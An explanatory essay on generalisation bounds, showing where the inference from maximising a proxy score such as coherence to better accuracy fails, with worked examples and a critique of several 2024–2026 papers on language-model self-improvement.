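# Whether maximising a proxy score tightens a generalisation bound, and where the inference fails

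## What is a generalisation bound, and how could a proxy score tighten it?

In machine learning, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new cases than on its training examples. The limit holds with a stated probability, and in most bounds it grows with the model's complexity. One approach to improving models is therefore to maximise a measurable score that rises as complexity falls, in the expectation that the bound will fall too. For example, in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study methods that make a language model's answers more consistent with one another, and they tie that consistency to the complexity term of a bound. Whether such a method also makes a model more accurate depends on what the bound limits.

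### Training error and true error

Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) introduces learning from labelled examples with a school exam. A teacher wants to use a student's average homework grade, out of 100, to predict whether the student will pass the final. Suppose the teacher has last year's grades and results for 500 students. These records are the labelled sample. A predictor is any rule that gives an answer for each input, such as "pass if the average is at least 60".

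If this rule gets 50 of the 500 students wrong, its training error is 10%. Its true error is the share of students it would get wrong in the whole population from which the 500 came, which nobody can observe directly. If the true error is 13%, the generalisation gap, true error minus training error, is 3 percentage points.

Everything that follows assumes that the 500 students are independent draws from one population and that future students come from the same population. If the school rewrites the exam, last year's records can't support a guarantee about this year's results.

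### Deriving the simplest bound

Start with one predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Each student then works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error, and the training error is the share of "wrong" in N tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a share can stray:

Pr( |training error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

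Call the acceptable chance of failure δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

With N = 500 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.061. In at least 95% of samples of this size, the training error of this one predictor is within about 6 percentage points of its true error.

Hoeffding's inequality covers a rule chosen before seeing the sample, but training picks one afterwards. If 1,000 rules each assign "pass" or "fail" to every possible student by coin toss, each has a true error of about 50%. On a sample of 500 students, their training errors vary by chance, and the lowest is typically near 43%. Choosing the rule with that error gives a gap of about 7 points, which exceeds the 6-point limit that held for each rule taken singly.

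The repair is to demand more certainty about each predictor, so that the chance of a failure anywhere among them still stays below δ. Before seeing the sample, give every predictor h a weight P(h), with weights that sum to at most 1. (The set of predictors may be infinite, as long as one can list them.) Then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each h with a failure probability of P(h)·δ in place of δ. The permitted deviation for h becomes

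ε(h) = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2N )

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here that sum is δ times the sum of the weights, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every predictor h in the set simultaneously has a gap of at most ε(h).

Seldin calls this result the Occam's razor bound and describes δ as a "confidence budget" to divide among the predictors. Many versions, including his, limit only how far the true error can exceed the training error, so they have ln(1/δ) where the formula here has ln(2/δ), a slight difference.

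Because the statement covers all predictors at once, the bound holds for the predictor that training ends with, even if training tried millions of candidates or optimised some score as hard as possible. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this freedom to search with a large, flexible model and evaluate the bound only on a small, compressed one.

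The weights, by contrast, must not depend on the sample. Otherwise, one could train first, give the selected rule a weight of 1, and wrongly apply the 6-point limit to whichever coin-toss rule happened to score best on the sample.

### Why the extra term measures complexity

For a given sample size and confidence, only ln(1/P(h)) differs from one predictor to the next. This term can be called complexity because it corresponds to the length of a code for h. Suppose someone wants to transmit predictors as strings of bits, with no string forming the start of another, so that the receiver always knows where one ends. A code with given lengths exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−length) over all the predictors is at most 1. This is the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) applies to bounds for language models. The weights must meet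 the same condition, so any code supplies a set of weights, P(h) = 2^(−length), and any set of weights supplies a code in which h takes about log2(1/P(h)) bits.

This number of bits is the description length of h. The complexity term ln(1/P(h)) is the description length multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69), so the two are the same quantity in different units.

When the weights sum to exactly 1, P is usually called the prior. Despite the name, P need not express a belief about which predictor is right. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that one can evaluate the bound with any prior, even one the training procedure never used. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not incorrect. A predictor's complexity also depends on the prior. The same rule may take 20 bits under one prior and 2,000 under another, so a claim that a method "reduces complexity"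 is incomplete unless the prior is specified.

Here are the limits for the exam example, with N = 500 and δ = 0.05.

| Predictor | Description length | Gap is at most |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 0 bits | 0.06 |
| One of 101 whole-number cut-offs for the average grade | 6.7 bits | 0.09 |
| A separate cut-off for each of five assignments | 33 bits | 0.16 |
| A predictor of 100 bits | 100 bits | 0.27 |
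| A predictor of 300 bits | 300 bits | 0.46 |
| An arbitrary yes or no for each of 1,000 students | 1,000 bits | 0.83 |

In the 300-bit row, the complexity term is 300 × 0.693 = 207.9, and ln(2/0.05) adds 3.7. Dividing the total of 211.6 by 2N = 1,000 gives 0.2116, and the square root of that is the limit, 0.46. For 100 bits, the total is 73.0 and the same calculation gives a limit of 0.27. Cutting the description to a third therefore lowers the limit by a factor of about √3, and tripling the sample would lower it by almost the same amount.

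These bit allowances are small, since 300 bits hold only about 38 characters of plain text at eight bits each. A language model with four billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 64 billion bits. If all of them counted, the limit on the gap would stay above 1 until the sample passed roughly 22 billion labelled examples. Useful bounds for large models therefore rely on compression. Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, measure its training error and the size of its compressed file, and put both numbers into the formula, with a small correction for marking where the file ends.

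Not every generalisation bound has a term of this kind. Older bounds, such as those built on the VC dimension, measure the richness of the whole set of candidate predictors and give every predictor in it the same limit. Seldin compares them to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance, whatever they go on to eat. A proxy score that distinguishes between predictors cannot tighten such a bound, because it can tighten only a bound whose complexity term depends on the individual predictor.

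### The PAC-Bayes form

The weighted union bound takes no account of how many other predictors would have done just as well. PAC-Bayes bounds do (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Here training produces a probability distribution Q over predictors, called the posterior, and each new prediction uses a fresh draw from Q. In one standard form, which Seldin derives, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

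average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

Both averages are over predictors drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It is zero when Q equals P, meaning the sample has not influenced the choice, and grows as Q concentrates on predictors that P gave little weight.

If Q puts all its probability on one predictor h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the result is the earlier bound, slightly loosened by the √N inside the logarithm. The divergence falls if Q spreads its probability over more predictors. Suppose that about a million predictors (2^20) of 100 bits each fit the sample equally well. A posterior spread evenly over all of them has a divergence equivalent to 80 bits, because there is no need to single out one of the million, which would take 20 bits.

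The prior limits how low such a bound can go. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, give an example with 500 data points and two predictors, one with no training errors and one with a training error of 50%. Using a formula closely related to the one above, a prior split evenly between them allows a bound on the true error as low as 6.2%. A prior that puts all its weight on a single predictor with a training error of 10% allows a bound no lower than 15.5%, even though the first prior has a higher mean training error, at 25%. The bound depends on how much weight the prior gives to good predictors, and the prior's average quality is a poor measure of that.

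### Valid, tight and vacuous bounds

A bound is valid if it holds with the stated probability, which the proof guarantees when its assumptions are met. A valid bound is vacuous if it rules nothing out, such as one that puts the true error at no more than 100%, or no more than 140%. Bounds for deep networks were long usually vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports that standard bounds based on parameter counts often exceed 100%. Some authors use a stricter standard and call a bound vacuous unless it guarantees a lower error than random guessing.

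A bound is tight if it lies close to the quantity it limits. The 83% bound in the last row of the table is valid but too loose to be useful. It comes from another of Seldin's examples, in which the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. With 1,000 students and 500 draws, some assignment of "even" and "odd" to the ID numbers fits the sample perfectly. For the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the population, its predictions are no better than guesses, so its true error averages at least 25%.

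Bounds for large models have become much tighter. Wilson cites a limit of 16.6%, at 95% confidence, on the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Zhu and colleagues tuned a four-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then compressed the change in its weights until the result was on average about 15,000 times more compressible than their ordinarily tuned models. Only the change needs to be described, because the original model exists before tuning starts. They had between 440,000 and 2.5 million examples in each of four fields, including mathematics and programming. The lowest accuracy their bounds allow is within 6–11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the untuned model's. When they skipped the extreme compression and used a standard set of added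 weights on the same model, the bounds were vacuous.

So the theory can produce informative bounds for modern models, at least at that scale and with very large samples. As in the exam example, these bounds no longer apply when the deployed model is used on a different distribution of tasks.

It is also easy to confuse a bound on the gap with a bound on the error. The formula limits the gap. To limit the true error one has to add the training error back:

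true error ≤ training error + bound on the gap

The guarantee is the lowest true accuracy that the bound allows, which is the training accuracy minus the bound on the gap. A rule that answers "pass" for every student has a tiny description and a tiny gap, but it is wrong about every student who fails. Two predictors from the table show the same effect. The first takes 300 bits to describe and has a training error of 5%, so its true error is at most 51%. The second takes only 100 bits but has a training error of 30%, so its true error is at most 57%. Although the second predictor is simpler and has a much tighter bound on the gap, its bound on the true error is worse.

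### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

A proxy score is a measurable quantity maximised in place of the one that matters. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and AI developers use a trained reward model's output as a proxy for what people want. Here the quantity that matters is true error, and the proxy stands in for low complexity. One such score is coherence, the log-probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, each predicted from those before it. Another is the flatness of the training loss around a network's final weights.

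Proxies have a well-known weakness called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score may track the goal well in ordinary cases but poorly in those that a strong optimiser seeks out. The law is a rule of thumb and has exceptions. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse how the damage depends on how the proxy differs from the goal.

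A generalisation bound can offer some protection against this, because it holds for every predictor at once, including whichever one the optimiser finds. If the proxy score were the bound itself, optimising it harder could not make the bound false. But the protection is limited, because the score, the complexity term and the true error are usually three different quantities.

### The inference in three steps

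Suppose a method raises some proxy score, and the description length of the model's answers falls from 300 bits to 100. With 500 labelled examples, the limit on the generalisation gap drops from 0.46 to 0.27. Inferring from this drop that the method has made the model better, perhaps by as much as 19 points, takes three separate steps, each of which can fail.

1. **A higher score means lower complexity.** The score may follow the complexity term among ordinary predictors and part from it among those that heavy optimisation finds, or it may measure description length under a different prior from the one in the bound.
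2. **Lower complexity means a lower bound.** The bound on the gap does fall, provided that the prior was fixed before the labelled sample, but the bound on the error rises if the simpler predictor fits the sample so much worse that the extra training error outweighs the saving.
3. **A lower bound means lower true error.** A bound is a ceiling, and the error beneath it can go up while the ceiling comes down: a predictor with a limit of 51% may have a true error of 8%, and its replacement, with a limit of 32%, a true error of 20%.

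## When does maximising coherence provably tighten a bound?

Whether a higher proxy score means lower complexity is usually an empirical matter, but for coherence it can be true by definition. Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers so that, under one particular prior, it equals minus the description length. Each extra bit of coherence then reduces complexity by one bit, which lowers the bound on the generalisation gap. This alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, and nearly everything Qiu and colleagues prove about accuracy also requires labels to fit.

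### Contexts, policies and coherence

The setting is semi-supervised learning, where someone has a large set of questions and the true answers to only some of them. Each question is a context, represented as a set of mutually exclusive possible answers. A deterministic policy π picks one answer for every context in the set, and its accuracy is the share of contexts for which it picks the true answer. These policies are the predictors of the previous section.

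To compute a policy's coherence, put the contexts in some order s₁, s₂, and so on. For each context, take the probability that a model gives to the policy's answer, given the policy's answers to all the contexts before it. Coherence is the sum of the logarithms:

χ(π) = Σₙ log2 p( π(sₙ) | π(s₁), …, π(sₙ₋₁) )

The score χ is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more coherent answers. The probabilities can come from exact Bayesian inference, from a language model with the earlier questions and answers in its prompt, or from a language model trained on them. In the last case, −χ is the total loss the model accumulates as it learns the policy's answers one after another.

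Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two questions: which sauce do you use for burgers, and which for dipping French fries? Suppose the model assigns these joint probabilities to the pairs of answers (the original has tiny values instead of zeros).

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

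Mayo is not the most probable answer to either question on its own. It has a probability of 0.3 on burgers, against 0.35 for mustard, and 0.3 on fries, against 0.35 for ketchup. But mayo on burgers makes mayo on fries certain, so the pair has probability 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and a coherence of log2 0.3 = −1.74. Mustard on burgers has probability 0.35, and ketchup on fries given mustard on burgers has probability 0.5, so that pair has probability 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51. The most coherent policy is therefore mayo for both.

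Starting with the fries gives the same two totals, because either order multiplies out to the joint probability. Qiu and colleagues require this property, the chain rule, so that coherence doesn't depend on the order of the contexts. Bayesian inference satisfies the chain rule exactly, but language models satisfy it only approximately, and how large their error can be is an open question.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method for labelling questions without supervision, uses a closely related score called mutual predictability. It conditions each answer on all the others, including the later ones:

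f(π) = Σₙ log2 p( π(sₙ) | all the other answers of π )

In the sauce example, mayo for both scores 0, since each answer makes the other certain, and mustard with ketchup scores −1 − 1 = −2. The ranking is the same as before. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores nearly agree when there are many weakly related contexts, because the later answers then add little to what the earlier ones already predict. But mutual predictability is not a description length. If it were, mayo for both would take zero bits, which would leave no code for any other policy. The weights 2^f are 1 for the mayo pair and 1/4 for each of the four other possible pairs, so they sum to 2, while a prior can sum to at most 1.

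### Why minus coherence is a code length

Coherence passes that test because 2^χ(π), summed over all deterministic policies, is exactly 1. Whatever the earlier answers, the probabilities of the possible answers to the last context sum to 1, so summing over those answers removes that context from the calculation. Repeating this step for each earlier context, back to the first, leaves a total of 1. So 2^χ(π) is a prior over deterministic policies, and −χ(π) is the description length of π under it.

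The code can be implemented with arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique that uses the sequence of conditional probabilities to encode the answers in about −χ bits, rounded up. A receiver with the same model can recompute the probabilities and decode the answers in order. Mayo for both takes 1.74 bits before rounding, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51.

This argument requires only one fixed order of the contexts. If a language model violates the chain rule, different orders define slightly different priors, but each is valid as long as the choice of order and model doesn't depend on the labelled sample.

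### Coherence inside the bound

Suppose the N labelled contexts are independent, uniform draws from the whole set. Theorem 5.2 of Qiu and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every deterministic policy π satisfies

|accuracy − training accuracy| ≤ √( (−2χ(π) + log2 e + log2(1/δ)) / 2N )

They give a sketch of a proof by way of PAC-Bayes. The weighted union bound gives a complete one in a few lines. Use the prior P(π) = 2^χ(π), so that ln(1/P(π)) = −χ(π)·ln 2. The permitted gap is then

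√( (−χ(π)·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2N )

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the coherence term here is roughly a third of the one in Theorem 5.2. The confidence term is also smaller, because ln(2/δ) is less than log2 e + log2(1/δ) for every δ below 1. This bound therefore implies Theorem 5.2 and is strictly tighter.

The slack matters in practice. For a policy of 300 bits, with 500 labels and δ = 0.05, their form limits the gap to 0.78, while the weighted union bound limits it to 0.46. For 100 bits, the limits are 0.45 and 0.27. The smaller constants are better for calculating a numerical bound, since the theory doesn't need the larger ones.

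Even so, the bound is hard to make small, because the description has to cover the answers to all the contexts, labelled or not, and so gets longer as questions are added. With 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 100 labels, the tighter form drops below 1 only if the whole policy takes fewer than about 283 bits to describe. That is 0.28 bits per question, so the model must give the policy's answers a typical probability of at least 0.82. To get the bound down to 0.2, all 1,000 answers together would have to fit into about six bits.

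The accuracy in the theorem also refers to accuracy on this particular set of questions, not on new questions from outside it. Qiu and colleagues compare this setup to transductive learning, where the aim is to fill in the missing labels of a known set.

### Trading coherence against training accuracy

Theorem 5.2 applies to every policy, including coherent but inaccurate ones. To get a guarantee about accuracy, Qiu and colleagues use structural risk minimisation, a classical method that maximises training accuracy minus a penalty for complexity. Their penalty is the right-hand side of Theorem 5.2, written r(π), so the objective is itself the guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

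Let π̂ be the policy that maximises this objective, and let π* be the policy that gives the true answer everywhere. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy(π̂) ≥ training accuracy(π̂) − r(π̂) ≥ training accuracy(π*) − r(π*) = 1 − r(π*)

The left-hand inequality follows from the uniform bound, and the middle one holds because π̂ maximises the objective. The last expression follows because the true answers fit every label.

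In Proposition 5.4, the guaranteed accuracy depends on the prior only through the coherence of the true answers. Few labels are enough if those answers are easy to encode under the model, but if the model assigns them low probability, the guarantee is worthless, however coherent some other policy may be.

The printed proposition gives a weaker bound than this short proof. It subtracts 2r(π*), because Qiu and colleagues derive it from a more general corollary that counts the gap twice. In their notation, the bound is 1 − √((2G + 2·log2(1/δ))/N), where G = −2χ(π*) + log2 e, which they call the optimality gap of the prior. The two bounds differ considerably when the true answers take 100 bits and δ = 0.05.

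| Form of the guarantee | 500 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 5.4 as printed | 9% | 71% |
| Short proof, same penalty | 55% | 86% |
| Short proof, penalty from the weighted union bound | 73% | 91% |

The proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that we can find π̂. Finding it exactly is infeasible for any sizeable set of questions, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of questions. Qiu and colleagues therefore search for coherent policies by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one answer at a time given the others. If the search stops short of the maximum, Proposition 5.4 no longer applies, but Theorem 5.2 still does, so we can compute its guarantee for the policy the search ended with.

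Increasing coherence lowers the guarantee under this objective if it saves too few bits to offset the extra mistakes on the labelled sample. At 300 bits and 500 labels, with the tighter constants, one extra mistake lowers training accuracy by 0.2 points, and offsetting it takes a saving of about 2.7 bits.

### Which prior is best?

Any model can supply the conditional probabilities, so there are as many versions of coherence as there are models. Theorem 5.5 ranks them. Let Q be a distribution over deterministic policies, such as the one that generates the true answers, and let P be the prior. By the argument above, structural risk minimisation reaches at least accuracy(π) − 2r(π) for every policy π at once, so it also reaches the average of that quantity over Q. The average description length of a policy from Q, encoded under P, is H(Q) + KL(Q‖P). The entropy H(Q) is the number of bits that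 the best possible code would need, and the divergence is the surcharge for using P instead. Writing L for log2(e/δ), the result is

accuracy ≥ (average accuracy under Q) − √(2L/N) − √(2/(N·L)) · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P))

up to a correction that vanishes as δ goes to zero.

The revised paper prints the last bracket differently, with H(Q) − KL(Q‖P) added to the accuracy. The positive sign on H(Q) must be a slip, because one line earlier the proof correctly gives the average of log2 P(π) as −H(Q) − KL(Q‖P). With the printed sign, the guarantee would improve as the true answers became more random. The error doesn't affect the choice of prior. H(Q) is the same for every P, so the best prior is still the one with the smallest divergence from Q.

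For language models, Qiu and colleagues assume that the pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that generates true answers. This assumption is plausible, and the theorem depends on it.

The δ in this theorem is a bigger problem than the sign. To obtain the formula, Qiu and colleagues expand a square root on the assumption that L is much larger than the policy's description length. Suppose the policy takes 300 bits and L is 3,000. Then δ is about 10^−903, an absurdly high confidence level, and the term √(2L/N) alone makes the guarantee vacuous unless there are more than 6,000 labels, or twenty per bit of description length. With 60,000 labels, the formula subtracts 0.32 for confidence and 0.03 for description length, and only the 0.03 depends on the prior. So when the approximation is accurate, the choice of prior hardly affects the guarantee.

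There is an easy way out. The square root is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average penalty is at most the penalty at the average description length. This gives

accuracy ≥ (average accuracy under Q) − √( (2L + 4·(H(Q) + KL(Q‖P))) / N )

for any δ, with no approximation. At δ = 0.05 and 60,000 labels, the same 300 bits now cost 0.14 in total, and nearly all of it comes from the description length. The advice to choose the prior closest to the data-generating distribution therefore rests on better ground than the limit in which Theorem 5.5 states it. It still takes many more labels than bits before the guarantee is worth anything.

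### Coherence without labels

ICM and debate between two copies of a model maximise only coherence, or something like it. Their objectives don't include training accuracy, so structural risk minimisation doesn't cover them.

For methods that never look at labels, raising coherence does not tighten the bound on the generalisation gap. Suppose such a method chooses a policy by coherence alone, and someone then draws 500 labelled questions at random to test it. Because the policy was chosen before the sample was drawn, the simplest bound for a single fixed predictor applies. The gap is at most 0.061 with 95% confidence, whether the policy takes 100 bits to describe or 10,000. The bound needs no complexity term because the labels did not influence the choice of policy. Coherence can therefore help such a method only by making its answers more accurate.

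Qiu and colleagues have an argument for why it might, and it begins with an identity. Let B stand for the answers to the labelled contexts and A for the policy's answers to the unlabelled ones. In the Bayesian case,

log P(A | B) + log P(B) = log P(B | A) + log P(A)

Since B is fixed, maximising log P(A | B) is the same as maximising log P(B | A) + log P(A). Here log P(A | B) is the coherence of the new answers under a model that has already learned the labelled ones, log P(A) is the coherence of the new answers on their own, and log P(B | A) measures how well they predict the known labels. Searching for coherence alone under a well-trained prior is therefore equivalent to searching for simplicity and fit together. On this view, the data a language model was pretrained on serves as its supervision.

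This resembles structural risk minimisation but falls short of it in two respects. Fit appears as a log-probability here, where structural risk minimisation counts correct answers. And the description length enters in full, where the penalty r(π) contains its square root. Conjecture 5.9 is that the two problems nonetheless have asymptotically the same solution if the number of unlabelled contexts is right, namely about

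(number of labelled contexts) × c² / 4r

where r is the mean number of bits per unlabelled answer, and c is the mean number of bits per labelled answer (predicted from the unlabelled ones) divided by the error rate on the labelled ones. With 1,000 labelled contexts, 0.5 bits per answer on both sides and an error rate of 25%, c is 2 and the formula recommends 2,000 unlabelled contexts. With many more than that, log P(A) swamps log P(B | A), and the search favours simple answers over answers that agree with the labels.

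The supporting argument is a heuristic. It assumes that log-probability rises linearly with accuracy, which Qiu and colleagues think is roughly right for fine-tuning after an initial phase but do not establish. It also assumes that the averages per context converge as contexts accumulate. They say they rely on the conjecture only for intuition and for choosing the number of contexts. So there is no theorem for self-improvement with no labels in the objective, which is the case people most want explained.

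Their own example gives a reason for caution. Suppose the table of sauces is a perfect prior, an exact record of what people like, and score a policy by how often it matches the answers of a randomly chosen person. Mayo for both is right 30% of the time on each question, while mustard with ketchup is right 35% of the time on each. The more coherent policy is less accurate even with a perfect prior, because coherence maximises the chance that all the answers are right at once (0.3 against 0.175), whereas accuracy counts them one by one. An example with two questions can't refute an asymptotic conjecture, and with enough labelled data the two criteria may well pick the same answers, but a proof would have to show when they do.

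### How the claim narrowed

Qiu and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in January 2026. Its abstract describes coherence as "optimal" among description-length regularisers, provided the regulariser comes from a pretrained model. It also presents debate, bootstrapping and ICM as special cases of coherence optimisation.

Qiu and colleagues made both claims more modest in the revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* the same year. In that version, maximising coherence with a pretrained prior maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Debate is still an exact instance, with the arguments for and against a proposition as the two contexts. Bootstrapping, where a model answers questions one at a time while seeing its earlier answers, is an approximation that gets worse as sampling becomes greedier. ICM is a close variant.

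The claim about debate holds only if the debaters take turns. In the paper's pseudocode, they reply simultaneously, each to the other's previous message, which makes the two arguments in any round statistically independent, the opposite of jointly coherent. In either case, Theorem 5.2 doesn't bound how often debate reaches the right verdict, because the coherence of two opposing arguments is not the description length of an answer to the question under debate.

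Qiu and colleagues call the optimality theorem "a worst-case lower-bound result rather than a demonstrated empirical advantage". It doesn't concern typical performance, and none of their experiments compares coherence with another regulariser. They would like to see coherence, entropy regularisation, a divergence penalty towards a reference policy, and consistency regularisation compared on one semi-supervised task with equal computing budgets. The methods would be judged by how well they generalise, not by the bound.

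### Guarantees that need no labels

Two other theories do prove something about self-improvement without labels, by promising something other than accuracy. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, use the word "coherent" for a model that gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent inputs, such as a sentence and its passive form. They take an existing model and replace it with the nearest coherent one, a step called projection. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure of distance, and averaging over inputs, their main theorem reads

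KL(ideal ‖ projected) ≤ KL(ideal ‖ original) − KL(projected ‖ original)

Maximising coherence provably tightens the bound whenever the ideal model is coherent and belongs to the class of models under consideration. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem for convex sets, the expected log-loss (the average of minus the log-probability of the true answer) then falls by at least the distance that the projection moved the model.

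For example, suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on one phrasing of a question and 0.4 on another, equally common phrasing. The nearest coherent model gives "yes" a probability of 0.71 on both. If the true answer is "yes", the average log-loss falls from 0.51 to 0.34. If it is "no", the average falls from 1.41 to 1.24. The improvement is 0.17 either way, and finding the coherent model doesn't require knowing the answer. But if each model always gives its more probable answer and the truth is "no", the original model is right on one phrasing and the coherent model is right on neither, so accuracy drops from 50% to zero even though log-loss improves.

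The guarantee also weakens when its assumptions are relaxed. If the ideal model is only nearly coherent, Mohri and colleagues still prove a strict improvement, provided the ideal model's distance from the coherent set is small compared with the distance the projection moved the original model. This condition can be very strict for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If no answer has a probability below 0.01, the ratio of the first distance to the second must be less than 1 to 40,000. With a finite sample of inputs and no further assumptions, their general result guarantees an improvement only when the projection moves the model by more than half the divergence between the original model and the ideal one, plus a margin for sampling error.

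Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start instead from the observation that language models are often better at judging an answer than at producing it. When answers are long, finding the most probable one is computationally hard, but computing the probability of a given one is easy. They define sharpening as training a model to produce the answers it already rates most highly, and in their theory the rating is the log-probability of the whole answer. One method samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model on the answers kept.

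Their theorems show that the amount of sampling this takes grows in proportion to coverage and with the inverse square of the share of prompts on which the method may fail. Coverage is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that answer comes up once in 50 samples on every prompt, coverage is 50. Huang and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower limit for any method that only samples answers and evaluates their probabilities.

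They guarantee that the sharpened model will reliably give the original model's most likely answer, but not that this answer is correct. They acknowledge assuming that it is a useful one, and they have some evidence for this. When Phi3.5-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, attempted the problems in the MATH benchmark, its correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones.

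Sharpening treats each prompt separately, so it would never pick mayo on the sauce questions. It would pick mustard or "other" for the burger, and ketchup or "other" for the fries. If the table accurately records people's tastes, these choices also match the most answers.

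## What must hold between a proxy score and the complexity term?

Coherence has a provable link to a bound because its definition makes it a description length. Any other score needs its own argument for such a link, and whether even coherence improves a guarantee depends on the other terms in the formula. The guarantee is training accuracy minus a penalty of √( (C(h)·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2N ), where C(h) is the description length of predictor h in bits.

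A higher score raises a valid guarantee if six conditions hold.

1. The score limits the description length from above for every predictor the search can reach.
2. The description length comes from a real prior, with weights that sum to at most 1.
3. Training accuracy falls by less than the penalty does.
4. There are labels, so N is greater than zero.
5. The prior does not depend on the labelled sample.
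6. The labelled questions come from the same distribution as the questions that matter.

Conditions 1 and 2 concern the step from score to complexity, and the other four concern the step from complexity to bound.

### A limit for every reachable predictor

For a higher score to tighten the bound, there must be a decreasing function g such that C(h) ≤ g(score of h) for every predictor h the search could return. Replacing the complexity term C(h) with g(score of h) then gives a looser but valid guarantee, which improves as the score rises. The guarantee stays valid if g(score of h) overstates complexity, but it can be false if g(score of h) understates the complexity of even one predictor the search could return, because a search for high scores tends to find such predictors.

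A score can correlate strongly with description length and still be badly wrong about the predictor that maximises it. Suppose a score estimates the description lengths of a million ordinary predictors to within 5 bits, and all of them take more than 30 bits. For one further predictor, the score implies 20 bits, but the true length is 500. This exception would barely change the correlation, yet maximising the score selects it. With 500 labels and δ = 0.05, anyone who trusted the score would bound the generalisation gap by 0.13, when the correct bound is 0.59.

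The number of parameters is an old proxy for complexity, and it has exceptions of this kind. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) compares polynomials with sine curves. Raising a polynomial's degree adds both parameters and flexibility. A classifier that answers "yes" wherever sin(αx) is positive has only one parameter, α, but for any n it can produce every pattern of answers on some set of n inputs. Its complexity is in the digits of α. If the inputs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and α is π times an odd whole number m, each answer depends on a different binary digit of m. Fitting 500 arbitrary labels takes an m of about 500 binary digits, so this one-parameter predictor needs about 500 bits.

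A small error in the score is tolerable if it has a known maximum. If the score never understates the description length by more than 10 bits, adding 10 bits to every predictor's score makes the bound valid again. For a score of 300 bits and 500 labels, this raises the limit on the gap only from 0.460 to 0.468.

Qiu and colleagues point out that their search still works as a procedure when a language model breaks the chain rule. But the search may then raise something other than the fixed-order log-probability that enters the bound. The remedy is to recompute coherence for the final policy, in an order chosen beforehand.

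### A real prior

Any score can be turned into weights 2^score. If the weights sum to Z greater than 1, dividing each by Z gives a proper prior but adds log2 Z bits to every predictor's complexity term. Coherence in a fixed order has Z = 1, so it adds no bits. For mutual predictability, Z was 2 in the sauce example and can be very large.

Suppose a quiz has K true-or-false statements, and its answer key is picked at random from all keys with an even number of "true" answers. A model predicts the answers using only this rule. Any K − 1 answers determine the remaining one, so each term of mutual predictability is log2 1 = 0, and every even key scores 0, the highest possible value. Coherence takes the answers in order. The first K − 1 each have probability 1/2 and the last is certain, so coherence is −(K − 1) and the description length is K − 1 bits.

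With three statements there are four even keys (all false, or any two true), and each takes two bits. With K statements there are 2^(K−1) even keys, each with weight 2^0 = 1, so Z is 2^(K−1). Rescaling therefore adds K − 1 bits to each key, the exact amount that mutual predictability left out.

Leaving those bits out can produce a badly false guarantee. Suppose the quiz has 1,001 statements, and 500 random draws (with repeats) reveal some of the answers. Someone copies the revealed answers, guesses the rest by coin toss, and changes one guess if necessary to make the number of "true" answers even. Training accuracy is 100% and mutual predictability is perfect. Treating that score as a description length of zero bits gives a guaranteed accuracy of 94%. The real accuracy would be about 70%, because the draws cover about 39% of the statements and about half of the guesses are wrong. With the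 correct length of 1,000 bits, the guaranteed accuracy is 17%, which is correct but too low to be useful.

Qiu and colleagues compare mutual predictability to pseudo-likelihood, which statistical physics uses as an easier-to-compute substitute for a joint probability. They expect the two scores to agree because later answers add little information. That reason does not apply to the quiz, where K − 2 of the other answers give no information about the remaining one, but all K − 1 together determine it.

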